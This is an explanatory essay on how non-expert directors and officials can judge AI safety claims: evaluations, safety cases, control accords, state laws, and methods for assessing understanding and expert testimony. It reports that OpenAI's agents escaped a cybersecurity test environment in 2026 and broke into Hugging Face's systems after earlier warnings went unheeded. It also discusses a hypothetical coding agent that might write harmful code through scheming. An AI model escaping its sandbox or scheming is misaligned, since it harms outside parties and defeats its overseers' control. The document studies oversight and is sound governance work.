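# What technical understanding non-expert decision makers need to judge AI safety claims

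## AI safety claims and the people who must act on them

An AI safety claim is a statement by the developer or user of an AI system that the system's risk, in a stated use, is acceptably low. Companies make such claims when they want to train a more powerful model, release one to the public, or use one in a bank or a hospital. The people who must approve or reject these plans are mostly executives, company directors and government officials. They are non-experts in the sense that few of them could redo the work behind the claim, however much they know about law, finance or running a company. People disagree about how much of the technical side these decision makers need to understand and how much they can safely leave to others.

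Suppose a company that develops AI models plans to release a new one on Monday. On the Thursday before, the four members of a board committee, none of whom has ever tested a model, receive a two-page summary. According to the summary, the new model is below the danger threshold for cyberattacks, meaning that it cannot yet give an attacker the degree of help that the company decided in advance to treat as dangerous. The committee can let the release go ahead or stop it, but stopping it will cost money and annoy many colleagues.

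### What lies behind the summary

The company's use of the word "below" is based on an evaluation, which is a test of what an AI system can do or tends to do under set conditions. If the company's staff gave the model 200 hacking tasks and counted how many it finished, the result would support a modest claim, such as "the model completed 47% of these tasks with these tools". Red-teaming is testing in which people or programs try to make a system fail or misbehave. It supports claims about safeguards, such as "twenty specialists spent two weeks trying to get past the model's refusals, and one of them managed it".

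The threshold comes from the company's safety framework, the developer's own rules for which abilities count as dangerous, how to measure them, and what to do when a model has them. AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025 (Artificial intelligence models* (2025) reproduces the text of the California law, which calls this a "frontier AI framework" and defines it as "documented technical and organizational protocols to manage, assess, and mitigate catastrophic risks". A framework supports a developer's claim that it set the threshold before it saw the result.

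A system card is the document a developer publishes with a model to report its tests and safeguards. It supports a claim like "we tested this model for help with biological weapons before release, and these are the results". A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use in a stated setting. It supports a claim like "with these filters and this monitoring, paying customers can use the model without an unacceptable risk of serious attacks", which is much closer to what the committee has to decide. A system card can contain a hundred pages of careful results without explaining whether they justify releasing the model on Monday.

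### From the test to the vote

In an invented example, the framework sets the danger threshold at 50% of 200 tasks, and the model completes 38% on the first run. An engineer then spends a week giving it better tools and more attempts, which specialists call elicitation, and the score rises to 47%. With 200 tasks, the margin of error is about seven points (1.96 × √(0.47 × 0.53 / 200) ≈ 0.07), so the model's success rate on tasks of this kind could plausibly be anywhere from 40% to 54%. A second week of elicitation might have raised the score further, but nobody knows by how much.

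The engineer writes an internal report that records the scores and the method. She leaves out most of what she saw, much of which has no column in the template: the runs that crashed, the dozen failed tasks on which the model came close, and her hunch that one good tool would have been enough for it to pass.

An executive's staff then condense her report into the two-page summary. They leave out the margin of error and the jump from 38% to 47%, which was perhaps the most informative part of the report because it showed how much the result depended on effort. They keep only the finding that the model was "below threshold", which is accurate but would have been equally accurate if the model had scored 4%.

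The last details are lost when the committee votes. The test covered one version of the model with one set of tools, but the minutes will record only a vote to release. Salespeople and customers may later hear that the board "approved the model's safety", with no mention of the conditions. Nobody in this chain has lied, and most of the shortening was reasonable, since four directors cannot read the records of 200 hacking attempts. But by Thursday the committee cannot tell whether the result was comfortable or close.

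Events at OpenAI in 2026 show two ways a warning can fail. In July, during cybersecurity evaluations, the company's models got out of their test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, an AI start-up. *OpenAI had warnings before its agents broke out* (Sabin, 2026) describes the technical report OpenAI later published on what had gone wrong. About two months before the breach, an internal team had noticed AI agents reaching the internet without permission. On June 27 a monitoring tool raised an alert, and the on-call staff decided that the evaluation did not need to stop. The company conceded that, with hindsight, some of these signals could have prompted an earlier response. The warning stopped near the bottom of the chain, with people who presumably knew far more about the technology than any director.

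Another warning did reach senior executives. According to Business Standard's *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn't doing enough about security* (2026), a reprint of New York Times reporting, two employees emailed them months before the breach to say that the company was not properly monitoring its newest models during testing. The executives answered that the tests had to move as quickly as possible so that the models could be released on time. The employees said no new security measures followed. They spoke anonymously, but the Times saw the messages. OpenAI's spokesman replied that the company takes every security report seriously and has internal channels for raising concerns, according to 杨's *消息称 AI 失控前 OpenAI 已接到员工警告，但高层选择无视* (2026), a Chinese digest of the same reporting. This is one company's experience, and it doesn't show how often such things happen elsewhere. But it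 suggests that a clearer summary would not always be enough.

### Who now has to decide

Within AI developers, executives have usually made the decision. According to the employees' account in 杨, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and its chief information security officer, Dane Stuckey, made most of the day-to-day security decisions, while the chief executive, Sam Altman, was not deeply involved.

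Directors have now taken on a formal part. On September 29, 2026 President Trump and leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. ("Super intelligence" is the term that Trump ordered federal agencies to use for AI on the same day.) The companies committed themselves to four layers of control, whose wording appears in Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (2026):

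1. **Internal controls.** Each company monitors its models' abilities and alignment (roughly, whether they behave as their makers intend) during training and deployment. The areas named include cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats, and the company must also ensure that its models do not break into other systems.
2. **An internal checking team.** Staff make sure that those controls are working as intended and that someone fixes any problems.
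3. **An external auditor or evaluator.** An independent outside body assesses whether the controls, monitoring and detection "are operating as intended".
4. **An independent board committee.** Directors oversee the people who run the controls, receive their reports and those of the internal and external auditors, and ensure that the company fixes what they find.

The imaginary committee of four is close to what six of the most important companies in the field have promised to set up. The promise is voluntary, and the Accord creates no new regulatory requirements (Mascellino, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, 2026), although the signatories said that turning the measures into law might eventually make sense. Trump called the Accord "morally binding". Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, told reporters it was only "a start", while the Trump adviser David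 Sacks treated it as more or less the finished job (Basu, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, 2026). Trump also said he was considering a ten-person board to police the safety of AI tools, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026), but he named no members.

The committee has to judge whether the controls are strict enough, but an auditor can truthfully report that every control is operating as intended even if the controls are too weak. If 50% of the hacking tasks was the wrong threshold, such an audit might not reveal it. The signatories also did not specify who may do the audits. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, objects that the Accord does not define a qualified assessor or independence and has no rule for conflicts of interest, so two companies could keep the same promise with assessments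 of very different rigour. She runs a firm that sells AI assurance and would gain from stricter standards, but the wording of the third layer supports her objection.

Officials receive some safety claims because state law requires developers to report them. California's SB 53, enacted in September 2025, requires large developers of frontier models to publish their safety frameworks. A developer is large if its annual revenue exceeds $500 million, and a model is a frontier model if its training took more than 10^26 computing operations. With each new model, a large developer must also publish summaries of its catastrophic risk assessments, their results, and the extent to which outside evaluators took part, and it may do so in a system card. The law defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that the model will contribute, in a single incident, to killing or seriously injuring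 more than 50 people or to more than $1 billion in damage. Developers must report a critical safety incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, and must alert a suitable authority within 24 hours if there is an imminent danger of death or serious injury. Large developers must also send that office a summary of any assessment of the risks from models they use internally, by default every three months.

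New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on January 1, 2027, is similar by design. The law firm Davis Polk (2026) lists the main differences: developers have 72 hours instead of 15 days to report an incident, reports go to the Department of Financial Services, and fines can reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Neither law requires developers to hire an outside auditor, though Illinois has since passed a law that will require one.

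Both statutes use the word "summaries", and much of what the public and the two state offices receive comes from the third link of the chain, after the margin of error may already have been left out. Developers may also redact parts of what they publish to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, as long as they describe and justify the redactions where they can and keep the full text for five years. The New York clause, which Public.Law's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1421* (2026) reproduces, follows California's almost word for word. California also exempts the incident reports and the internal-use summaries from its public records law, so an outside specialist who wanted to check them could not simply ask for a copy.

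### Knowledge, access and time

A decision maker may be unable to judge a safety claim because they lack technical knowledge, access to the evidence, or time. Fixing one of these problems may do nothing for the others, so it does not help that people often group them together as "not understanding AI".

One way to tell them apart is to imagine an experienced evaluator in a director's seat that Thursday. If she has the engineer's full report, as the other directors do, she may see at once that 47% after only a week of elicitation is too close to 50% to be reassuring. In that case the committee lacked knowledge, and many directors say in surveys that they have little. If she has only the two-page summary, she is nearly as stuck as everyone else because it leaves out the figures she needs, so the committee lacks access. If the company offers her all its records but reading them properly would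 take three weeks, the committee lacks time, and training in machine learning would not solve that by Monday.

Technical knowledge and access to evidence also tend to belong to different people. A university researcher may be able to critique an evaluation in detail but has only the published system card to work from. A company director can ask staff for almost any document but may not know which one to request or how to interpret it. A customer choosing between AI products often has neither the knowledge nor the access. Desai says such a buyer should ask who the assessors were, how well qualified they were for the job, and which of the product's safeguards their review covered or left out. Asking these questions takes little technical knowledge, but someone has to be willing to answer them.

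A shortage of time gets less attention than the other two shortages, and unlike them it is often somebody's choice. A draft federal order on reviewing powerful models before release would have given the government 90 days with them. According to PPC Land's *Trump signs AI order reviving the safety review he abolished* (2026), Trump put off signing that version after industry pushback, and the order he eventually signed allows 30. The OpenAI executives in the Times report had access, since their own staff had warned them in plain enough language that nobody was properly watching the models during tests. They said they lacked time, and the deadline was their own company's release schedule. Executives with a firmer technical grasp might have seen how serious the warning was and accepted a delay. The reporting does not settle whether they would have, and that question is an important part of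 the disagreement over what decision makers need.

Some people think decision makers must understand the safety argument well enough to reconstruct and defend its main steps. Others think this asks too much, and that decision makers should instead learn to judge the experts who make the argument by their record, their interests and whether other experts agree with them. Still others would leave the checking to independent auditors with access to the developer's non-public information. The decision maker would then need to know only whether the auditor is competent, what the audit covered, and whether the auditor was free to report bad news.

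## The view that decision makers must follow the safety argument themselves

The first argument for this view is about accountability. Suppose the four directors vote for the release, and two months later a criminal group uses the model in a serious attack. A regulator or a court will ask them why they thought the release was safe. If they answer that the engineers said the model was below the threshold, they have explained whom they trusted but given no reason to think the model was safe. Bloomfield (2026), in *Understanding*, extends a principle from British nuclear regulation to critical systems in general. The principle is that the people who decide should understand the risks well enough to make a valid decision and accept responsibility for it.

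Decision makers also have a more practical reason to follow the argument, which applies even if nobody sues. A safety argument holds only under certain conditions, and those conditions can change. In April the sales staff may ask to let customers connect the model to their own hacking tools. A director who remembers only that the model was "below threshold" will treat the request as a commercial question. To realise that the company no longer has a safety argument for the product it wants to sell, the director needs to know that the result came from one version of the model with one set of tools. New evidence can also undermine the argument. If researchers elsewhere find that a cheap add-on raises scores on similar tasks by ten points, the argument for the release no longer holds, but only someone who knows what it depended on will notice. The engineers may not tell the board, since they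 may not know which of their results the board relied on.

A safety case used to be fairly good evidence that somebody understood the system, because it was so hard to write. Bloomfield (2025), in *People struggle to produce good assurance cases*, suggests that engineers often produce a good case because the effort of writing it teaches them how the system works. (An assurance case is an argument that a system has some important property, such as safety.) They also struggle with long, tangled documents, which teaches them much less. If an AI system drafts the whole case, the engineers are spared both kinds of effort.

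Graydon and Lehman (2025), at NASA, raised a similar worry in *Examining Proposed Uses of LLMs to Produce or Assess Assurance Arguments* after reviewing 14 works on the subject. They think the hard part of a safety argument is the thinking, and that people are tempted to cut it short when they automate the work. This point about people still holds, though their doubts about what language models can write may be out of date.

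*Evaluating Assurance Cases as Text-Attributed Graphs for Structure and Provenance Analysis* (Ikhwantri and Marijan, 2026) gives some idea of how a document can look right without being right. It compared 217 assurance cases written by an older model, GPT-4o, with only seven written by humans. The AI versions covered between 75% and 99% of the points in the human versions, but the links showing which points support which matched much less well, scoring 0.18 and 0.50 in the two collections, where 1 is a perfect match. Current models presumably do better. That makes the problem worse in one respect, because a reader can infer even less from a polished document about whether anyone at the company understands it.

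Readers are also poor judges of their own understanding. Psychologists have found that people tend to believe they know how a complicated thing works until they have to explain it step by step. Bloomfield expects reviewers of safety cases to likewise mistake familiarity or fluent writing for understanding.

### Simplifications that are true enough

Requiring directors to understand the safety argument would be hopeless if it meant knowing everything the engineers know. The philosopher Catherine Elgin (2022) sets a more manageable standard in *Models as Felicitous Falsehoods*, where she holds that to grasp something is to be able to use it for one's own ends. By that standard, someone who can recite a safety argument but cannot draw a conclusion from it has not grasped it.

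Elgin also holds that people often understand a subject through false statements. Her main example is the equation for an ideal gas, pV = nRT, which relates the pressure p, volume V and temperature T of an amount n of gas (R is a constant). It treats the molecules as spheres that do not attract one another. Both assumptions are false, but at low pressure this makes almost no difference. More accurate equations add terms for the forces between molecules, but in many cases those terms would only hide the simple relation that the user needs to see. "Too much information is an impediment to understanding," Elgin writes. She calls such a useful inaccuracy a felicitous falsehood.

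In her 2017 book *True Enough*, Elgin accepts a claim if it is close enough to the truth for the purpose at hand, so a falsehood can be felicitous for one purpose and not for another. An economist can explain overall car sales by pretending that all buyers are rational, because their quirks cancel out. A psychologist who wants to know why teenage boys like flashy cars can't make that assumption, because she is studying those quirks.

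The evaluation in the committee's summary contains a simplification of this kind, since it uses 200 hacking tasks to represent everything real attackers might try. Everyone involved knows that the tasks don't cover every attack. The simplification may be true enough for comparing the new model with last year's, but not nearly true enough for promising a hospital that the model cannot help anyone break into its network. A director can understand this without having seen any of the tasks.

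Elgin judges an account largely by whether its parts support one another, and a reviewer of *True Enough* found her vague about what role that leaves for truth. The objection matters to safety engineers too, because a safety case can be perfectly consistent and still wrong. Bloomfield, who builds on Elgin's work, answers that the account must also be tied to the world through test results, incidents and operating experience that bear on its claims. Some philosophers doubt that the falsehoods in a simplified account ever add to understanding. The director does not need to settle that dispute, because on either view she has to know how far the simplification departs from the truth and whether her decision would still be sound despite the difference.

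### How the method works

*Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, August 2026) turned these ideas into a procedure with two main documents. Specialists write an Understanding Basis, which explains why the available understanding is good enough for a particular decision. The decision maker then writes a Personal Understanding Statement, which explains why her own grasp of it is good enough.

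The Understanding Basis starts from an ordinary safety case, to which the specialists add several analyses. They check whether the argument stays coherent when people try to refute it, and whether the evidence is relevant to the claims. They list the simplifications and judge whether each is true enough. They also compare the case with what people in other fields know, and explain any surprises. Finally, they check whether the argument is consistent only because somebody left out awkward facts, played down a colleague's dissent or drew the boundary of the system too narrowly.

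The Personal Understanding Statement makes a single claim, "My understanding is sufficient to make decision D", on the basis of that document. To support it, the decision maker must show that she understands four things, which the method calls objects of understanding:

- **The safety justification:** the claims, the evidence and the reasoning that connects them.
- **The system in context:** what the company will actually deploy, and where. For the committee this means the model with the tools and customers it will have on Monday, which may differ from the version in the test.
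- **The decision:** what it is for, and what follows if it is wrong.
- **The choice of frame:** why the company is asking this question and not another. The directors have to vote on a general release, but someone could have asked them about a trial with fifty vetted customers.

Barrett and colleagues treat choosing the right frame as a requirement. A director who chooses the wrong one may answer the wrong question even if they understand everything else.

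For each of the four she needs five capabilities. The examples here apply them to the committee's decision.

| Capability | What the decision maker can do | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Reason | Trace how the main claim follows from the evidence | Set out why a score under 50% should mean a low risk of serious attacks |
| Explain | Tell the argument in her own words and take questions on it | Explain the release to a journalist without notes |
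| Predict | Say how the argument would behave if something changed | Say which claims fail if customers bring better tools |
| Challenge | Raise doubts, and spot simplifications that carry too much weight | Ask how the 200 tasks differ from a real attack |
| Revise | Say how the argument would have to change to support the decision, and whether that is feasible | Name the new evidence that would let her vote yes |

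She can rely on other people for some of this. For each part of the argument, she states which of two ways of understanding she relies on, direct grasp or warranted deference. Direct grasp means she can reconstruct, explain and defend that part herself. Warranted deference means she cannot, but she knows what role the part plays and can give reasons for trusting the people who understand it. This makes the view much less extreme than the slogan that directors must understand the technology. Barrett and colleagues mostly leave open the large question of what counts as a good reason for trusting those people.

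The method also tests the decision maker's understanding rather than just taking her word for it. The tests should make it hard for her to accept a document merely because it reads well. She might have to retell part of the formal argument as a story, or defend the case without an AI assistant's help. An expert might give her a plausible analysis that contains errors and ask her to find them. She also records any unease she feels about the case, even if she cannot say where it comes from, and the specialists look for a cause.

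The statement ends with a list of what the decision maker does not understand. For each item, she records how well she understands it (not at all, its role only, partially or fully) and whether her decision depends on understanding it. If it does, she must learn more, defer to someone else and state why, or decline to decide. Otherwise, she only has to record the gap.

### A director who cannot explain the test

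Suppose one of the four directors spent her career in hospital finance. She does not know how the hacking evaluation gives the model its tasks or how a program checks whether the model has finished one, and an engineer's explanation has not helped much.

But she can say what follows if the evaluation is wrong. The case for releasing the model without extra safeguards depends on its being unable to give attackers much help, and the only evidence for that is the score. If the true figure is above 50%, the company will have released a model that its own framework classes as dangerous. She also knows that the company runs the model on its own computers, so it could withdraw access later, though it could not undo an attack that had already happened. In the terms of the method, she has direct grasp of the decision and of the test's place in the argument, and relies on warranted deference for the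 workings of the test. Her register might include these entries:

| Item | Grasp | Does the decision depend on it? | What she does |
|---|---|---|---|
| How the software gives the model its tasks and marks them | Its role only | No, only the result matters | Records the gap and takes no action |
| Whether the 200 tasks resemble real attacks | Its role only | Yes | Defers to an outside security specialist and writes down why she trusts him |
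| Whether more elicitation would push the score past 50% | Partially | Yes | Asks for another week of testing, or votes no |

The last entry is the most useful. She can't defer to the engineer about a second week of elicitation, because the engineer doesn't know either. A committee that trusts its experts can easily overlook the difference between what only the experts understand and what nobody does.

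The first entry shows the method's greatest weakness, which is that she has to know quite a lot about a subject to judge that a gap in her understanding of it doesn't matter. If the marking program counts a task as failed whenever the model succeeds by an unusual route, then how the software works matters a great deal, yet she has filed it under "no action". In Barrett and colleagues' trial, one participant wrote that the decision did not depend on the AI model's internal design, but added the abbreviation for "if I understand correctly".

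### A fictional company and an argument about extinction

That trial concerned a fictional company called RobotCorp, whose robots share a workspace with people in places like car factories. Its chief executive wants to use an AI coding agent, built on Google's Gemini 2.5, to write the robots' software. The agent might write harmful code, either by mistake or through scheming, which means secretly pursuing its own aims. A team of four, with backgrounds in safety engineering, decision strategy, autonomous vehicles and philosophy, worked on the problem for 12 weeks, playing both the specialists and the decision makers. A team leader and Bloomfield, who had developed the method, supported them.

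The team began with a safety case that Google DeepMind had published, but soon found that RobotCorp could not rely on it. DeepMind had written it for use inside Google, under Google's own oversight. It concerned "severe" harm, which the team took to mean more than $1 billion, while RobotCorp wanted to keep losses below $10 million. It also left several serious objections unanswered. The team narrowed the proposed use and redesigned the system around the agent. Finally, they changed the decision from whether to deploy the agent to whether to keep paying for safeguards and evidence that might justify deploying it later.

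Barrett and colleagues report as their main finding that checking whether they understood the case well enough led them to improve the system and ask a better question. Writing the personal statements also exposed gaps in the understanding of people who had helped build the case. The participant who examined the decision admitted to not understanding at all where the case's central target, a probability of 1 in 10,000, came from. Another was uneasy because the argument seemed so complete, and warned that a skilfully made case can make readers think they understand it before they do.

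They also applied the method to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the 2025 book in which Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that superintelligent AI built with current techniques would destroy humanity. The team divided the argument into four claims: such AI is reachable with current techniques, its goals would be incompatible with human survival, it would overpower human control, and the first failure would be final. Yudkowsky and Soares call for an international treaty against building it, which depends on two further claims that the team judged the book to argue far less fully: that a treaty is the best way to avert the catastrophe, and that governments must sign it now. Examining the frame is useful here because a head of government could accept the whole argument about extinction and still not know whether to sign. The team ran out of time before writing a personal statement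 for this case, but they expected deference to be harder to justify because nobody has experience with a system that doesn't exist.

All this is evidence that people can carry out much of the procedure, but not that the procedure improves decisions. The team devised tests for decision makers but never gave them to any decision makers, so nobody knows whether a real director could pass, or whether those who pass make better choices than those who fail. Each participant examined only one of the four objects of understanding, while a real decision maker would need to understand all four. Without a comparison group, the study also can't rule out that half a dozen thoughtful people who spent 12 weeks on an ordinary safety case would have concluded that RobotCorp wasn't ready to deploy.

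### Time and rehearsal

The obvious objection is that the method takes too long. The team produced only a sketch in 12 weeks, and they said a real case would need much more effort. Company directors have other duties, and the committee has only until Monday.

Part of the reply is that the register shows people what they can skip. The director in the example can ignore how the software works and concentrate on the two gaps her vote depends on. The team also stopped developing any branch of the argument once they found a serious objection to it, and changed the plan instead. They recommend starting the statement early and building it up alongside the system, so that it is more than a form to sign at the end. These answers are reasonable for a committee that joins months before a release, but they do little for one that first sees a summary on Thursday. That committee can still honestly record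 "insufficient", one of the method's three verdicts along with "sufficient" and "sufficient subject to reservations".

In a large company deference also saves time, but it can go too far. A chief executive may defer to the chief technology officer, who defers to the head of research, who defers to the safety engineers. Barrett and colleagues raise this problem and do not solve it. If most of the statement consists of deference, the view is nearly the same as its rival, on which decision makers should mainly judge experts. It still requires the chief executive to know what each deferred part is for and what happens if it is wrong. That seems to mean a short list of consequences that a busy person could learn in an afternoon, provided that somebody has drawn it up.

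People can also rehearse the answers. A company in a hurry to release a system could coach its directors, and an AI system could write them excellent explanations in their own style. Several of the proposed tests try to prevent this by asking questions whose answers are hard to memorise. In one, an expert prepares a set of changes to the system and keeps them secret until the test, and the decision maker has to get at least five out of six predictions right or give good reasons for them. In another, she looks for two or three planted errors without knowing how many there are. She may also have to write down a prediction before a test result comes in.

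Other tests would be easy to game. The participants proposed to mark some of the answers themselves and to settle others by consensus within the project group, and the expert who sets the hidden questions might well work for the company that wants the release. Outside examiners would help, but they would take more time and need access to confidential material. Rehearsal still has some value, because a director who has memorised what would overturn the safety argument is more likely to notice it than one who has never thought about it.

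### Telling a decision maker how sure the specialists are

A director may follow every step of an argument and still not know how confident its authors are in it. Safety cases usually end in a flat statement such as "deploying the AI system does not pose unacceptable cyber risk". *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (Barrett, Fox and colleagues, 2025) explores ways to express that confidence, and tries putting a number on it for a fragment of a case about cyberattacks. The fragment has seven elements, all of which must hold for the conclusion to follow. If the elements are independent, 95% confidence in the conclusion requires about 99.3% confidence in each element (0.993⁷ ≈ 0.95). With 95% confidence in each, confidence in the conclusion falls to about 70%. A full safety case has far more than seven elements, and many of the numbers would be experts' guesses about the future.

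They concluded that such figures are more useful for comparing options than for measuring how far to trust the case. In an illustration with made-up numbers, confidence in one claim starts at 17%. Settling one doubt raises it to 25%, while settling another raises it only to 20%. None of these figures is very credible on its own, but a committee that can fund only one more investigation can use them to choose which doubt to investigate. Several independent arguments for the same claim might also support more confidence than a single chain of reasoning.

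For executives, Barrett and colleagues recommend a diagram that separately shows the quality of the evidence, the quality of the argument, how much outside specialists agree, and the numerical confidence. A short accompanying text should define the important words. For instance, "unacceptable risk" might mean more than a stated probability of losing more than a stated sum. They also suggest a signed statement in which the case's reviewer explains why the judgement is sound and which doubts he or she explored. The Personal Understanding Statement grew out of this idea.

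They advise writing "a 10% chance of harm" instead of "a 90% chance of no harm", because people tend to accept more risk when they hear the reassuring version. This pushes the decision towards caution, and a board might fairly ask to see both versions. They also want someone other than the designers to test such diagrams on their intended readers in randomised trials, but they give no results for their own diagrams.

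DeepMind had not said how much confidence its various claims needed. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026), written by the case's outside reviewers, recommends the simpler step of asking a developer how confident it is in its main claim, or at least which parts of the case it thinks are weakest. Ideally the reviewer picks out the weakest parts before hearing the developer's answer. A director can do this in an afternoon without any mathematics. If the director in the invented example had asked, the engineer would probably have told her about the hunch missing from the summary, that one good tool would have been enough for the model to pass the threshold.

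## The view that decision makers should judge the experts, not the evidence

A second view is that decision makers should learn to judge how far to believe experts. A director can ask an engineer for the weakest part of her safety case, but must still decide how far to believe the answer. The director will never know as much as the engineer about hacking evaluations, but can find out what she has examined, who pays her, who agrees with her and how often she has been right. Philosophers call this second-order evidence, which is evidence about the people making a claim rather than the claim itself.

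*Epistemic Dependence* (Hardwig, 1985) is the classic defence of relying on other people's knowledge. Hardwig believed in relativity although he had struggled with first-year calculus and could not read the papers that supported the theory. He argued that his belief was still rational because he had good reasons to think that physicists had good reasons for it. If such beliefs were irrational, people would become less rational as their society's knowledge grew, because each person can check only a small part of it.

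From this he concluded that "rationality sometimes consists in refusing to think for oneself". A patient who reads up on his symptoms and then diagnoses himself replaces a better opinion with a worse one. A director who takes a two-day course in machine learning and then overrules the evaluation team because the tasks looked easy would make the same mistake.

*The Third Wave of Science Studies* (Collins and Evans, 2002) describes two occasions on which the public saw the evidence directly and misread it. In July 1984 Britain's electricity board crashed a train into a flask for spent nuclear fuel, and television viewers were reassured to see the flask survive. Other specialists noticed that the test had no rails beyond the point of impact, which might have pierced the flask, and no wheels on the flask's wagon, which might have dug into the ground and worsened the blow. That December, American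 agencies crashed a Boeing 720 to test a fuel meant to reduce fires. The plane burned, which alarmed viewers, and newspapers called the fuel a failure, but according to specialists the crash was more severe than planned and some passengers could have escaped. These are only two cases, which Collins and Evans chose to make a point, but a board watching a live demonstration of a model refusing dangerous requests is in much the same position.

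Hardwig's defence holds only if the chain of trust ends with somebody who has the evidence. Deference through many people inside a company can be reasonable if the engineers at the end of the chain ran the tests, but not on a question that nobody there has tested, such as the effect of a second week of elicitation.

### Five things a non-expert can check

Hardwig thought a layperson asking good questions could expose only the more obvious quacks. Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, was more hopeful. He considered a novice who hears two experts contradict each other and has no time to become an expert herself. He listed five things that might help her choose between them: the arguments they exchange, whether other experts agree with them, their credentials and standing, their interests, and their track records.

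A novice usually can't tell whether an expert's premises are true, but she can watch how the experts argue. If one answers every objection and the other answers none, the first probably knows more. Anderson (2011), in *Democracy, Public Policy, and Lay Assessments of Scientific Testimony*, gives an example. Someone who rejects evolution says that there are no transitional fossils. A palaeontologist lists a series of fossils leading from a four-legged land animal to modern whales, and the first speaker simply repeats his claim. Even a listener who knows no anatomy can see that he hasn't answered the palaeontologist.

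The same check works on a company that keeps repeating "below threshold" after a critic points out that it spent only a week on elicitation. It is much less reliable when both sides reply. Goldman himself warns that well-coached witnesses can seem better informed than they are, and Grundmann, in *Experts*, gives debating skill almost no weight because a quack can debate as well as a real expert.

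Goldman treats a degree as a kind of agreement with the expert, because the people who awarded it vouch for the holder's methods and knowledge. AI safety has no equivalent of a medical licence, and a doctorate in machine learning shows that someone can do research on models, not that they know whether a hacking test was thorough. Credentials can also exclude the right people. After the Chernobyl accident, radioactive fallout contaminated the hills of Cumbria in northern England. The local sheep farmers knew how their sheep and the rainwater behaved on those hills, but government scientists were reluctant to take their advice. Collins and Evans call these farmers experts without certificates. A board that listened only to people with doctorates might also ignore a self-taught hacker.

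**Interests.** A novice can often find out who pays an expert, and this is worth knowing. Goldman cites a 1999 study of published reports on new cancer drugs, which found unfavourable conclusions in 38% of the reports sponsored by non-profits and 5% of those sponsored by drug companies. Part of that gap may exist because companies funded studies of drugs they already expected to do well. Even so, a reader learns little from a favourable report if its sponsor almost never publishes unfavourable ones.

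Many of the people who know most about an AI model work for its developer, so a committee that ignored them all would hear from hardly anyone who had seen the evidence. It makes more sense to ask whether what they say helps or hurts them. The OpenAI employees who warned executives about poor monitoring were arguing against their own company's release schedule, so they deserved more attention than a colleague who said that all was well. Critics have interests too, since some sell testing services and others raise money by warning about AI.

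Goldman thinks an expert's **track record** may be the novice's best evidence. His example is a prediction that there will be an eclipse over Santa Fe on a certain day in 2130. Only a specialist can assess it today, but anyone can check it on the day. An expert who keeps making such predictions and keeps being right must know something that other people don't.

A developer's track record is a poor way to judge its safety claims about severe harm. If a developer has called ten models safe and none has caused a disaster, its record is perfect. But it would have had about a 60% chance of that record even if each release had carried a 5% chance of disaster (0.95¹⁰ ≈ 0.60). If a director initially thought it equally likely that each release carried that risk or that none carried any, ten releases without a disaster should make her only about 63% confident that there was no risk.

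Levy (2024), in *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem*, describes a related problem with car mechanics. A driver can tell that her new brake pads work, but not whether she needed them. Similarly, a company that adds an expensive filter to its model and then sees no attacks can't tell whether it needed the filter.

The committee can partly get around the problem by asking the engineer for predictions that can be checked soon. Before each test, she could write down a range that she is 90% sure will contain the score. If only 12 of her next 20 scores fall within her ranges, she is overconfident, and a director can work that out by counting. This exercise would show how well she knows her tests, but not how well the tests predict real attacks.

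### When a second opinion counts

The remaining item on Goldman's list, agreement among experts, is the one that committees probably lean on most. It is also the one for which he does some mathematics, using Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of new evidence. In its simplest form:

odds afterwards = odds beforehand × (chance of hearing this if the claim is true ÷ chance of hearing it if the claim is false)

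In a hypothetical case, a director thinks a model is as likely to be below the danger threshold as not. An expert who is right 80% of the time, whether or not a model is below the threshold, tells her that this one is. She would hear this 80% of the time if it were true and 20% of the time if it were false, so the odds that it is true rise to 4 to 1, a probability of 80%.

Suppose two experts are each right 80% of the time, and the second agrees with the first. How much the second opinion adds depends on how likely the second expert was to agree if the first had been wrong.

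| How the second expert reached his view | Chance that he agrees if the first is right | Chance that he agrees if the first is wrong | Probability after hearing both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entirely on his own | 80% | 20% | 94% |
| Copied the first half the time, judged for himself otherwise | 90% | 60% | 86% |
| Always copies the first | 100% | 100% | 80% |

In the top row, the second expert's agreement multiplies the odds by another 4, to 16 to 1. In the bottom row it multiplies them by 1, so the director learns nothing from it, even though the copier is as accurate as the person he copies. A hundred copiers would add nothing either. Goldman also shows that a follower's support can be uninformative even if he doesn't always agree with the first expert. If he backs the first expert only 40% of the time, but is just as likely to do so when the first expert is wrong as when he is right, his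 support adds nothing.

So a minority can be the better guide. Suppose five experts are each right 80% of the time. Three say the model is below the threshold, but two of them are merely repeating the third. The other two say it is above, and each ran their own tests. That leaves one independent opinion against two, so the probability that the model is below the threshold is 20%.

Much of the apparent agreement about AI models probably comes from experts relying on the same source. If an engineer, her manager and the head of safety all tell the committee that the model is below the threshold, but all three rely on one run of 200 test tasks, the committee has heard only one independent opinion. Outside academics who have read only the system card may add little more.

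Experts are rarely fully independent of each other, but Goldman's argument requires only partial independence, and he describes two ways to get it. A second expert can use different evidence from the first, for instance by running different hacking tasks with different tools. Or the second expert can start from the first's reasons and seriously try to refute them, as the outside reviewers of Google DeepMind's scheming case did. Either way, the second expert might notice a mistake that the first missed. Auditors with access to the model could provide both kinds of second opinion.

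### How far AI experts disagree

The committee will not find an expert consensus to follow on the largest questions. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace et al., 2024) reports a survey of 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI venues. About 68% thought good outcomes from superhuman AI were more likely than bad ones. Yet between 38% and 51%, depending on the wording of the question, gave at least a 10% chance of an outcome as bad as human extinction. They answered in 2023, and AI has changed so much since then that the percentages may now be very different.

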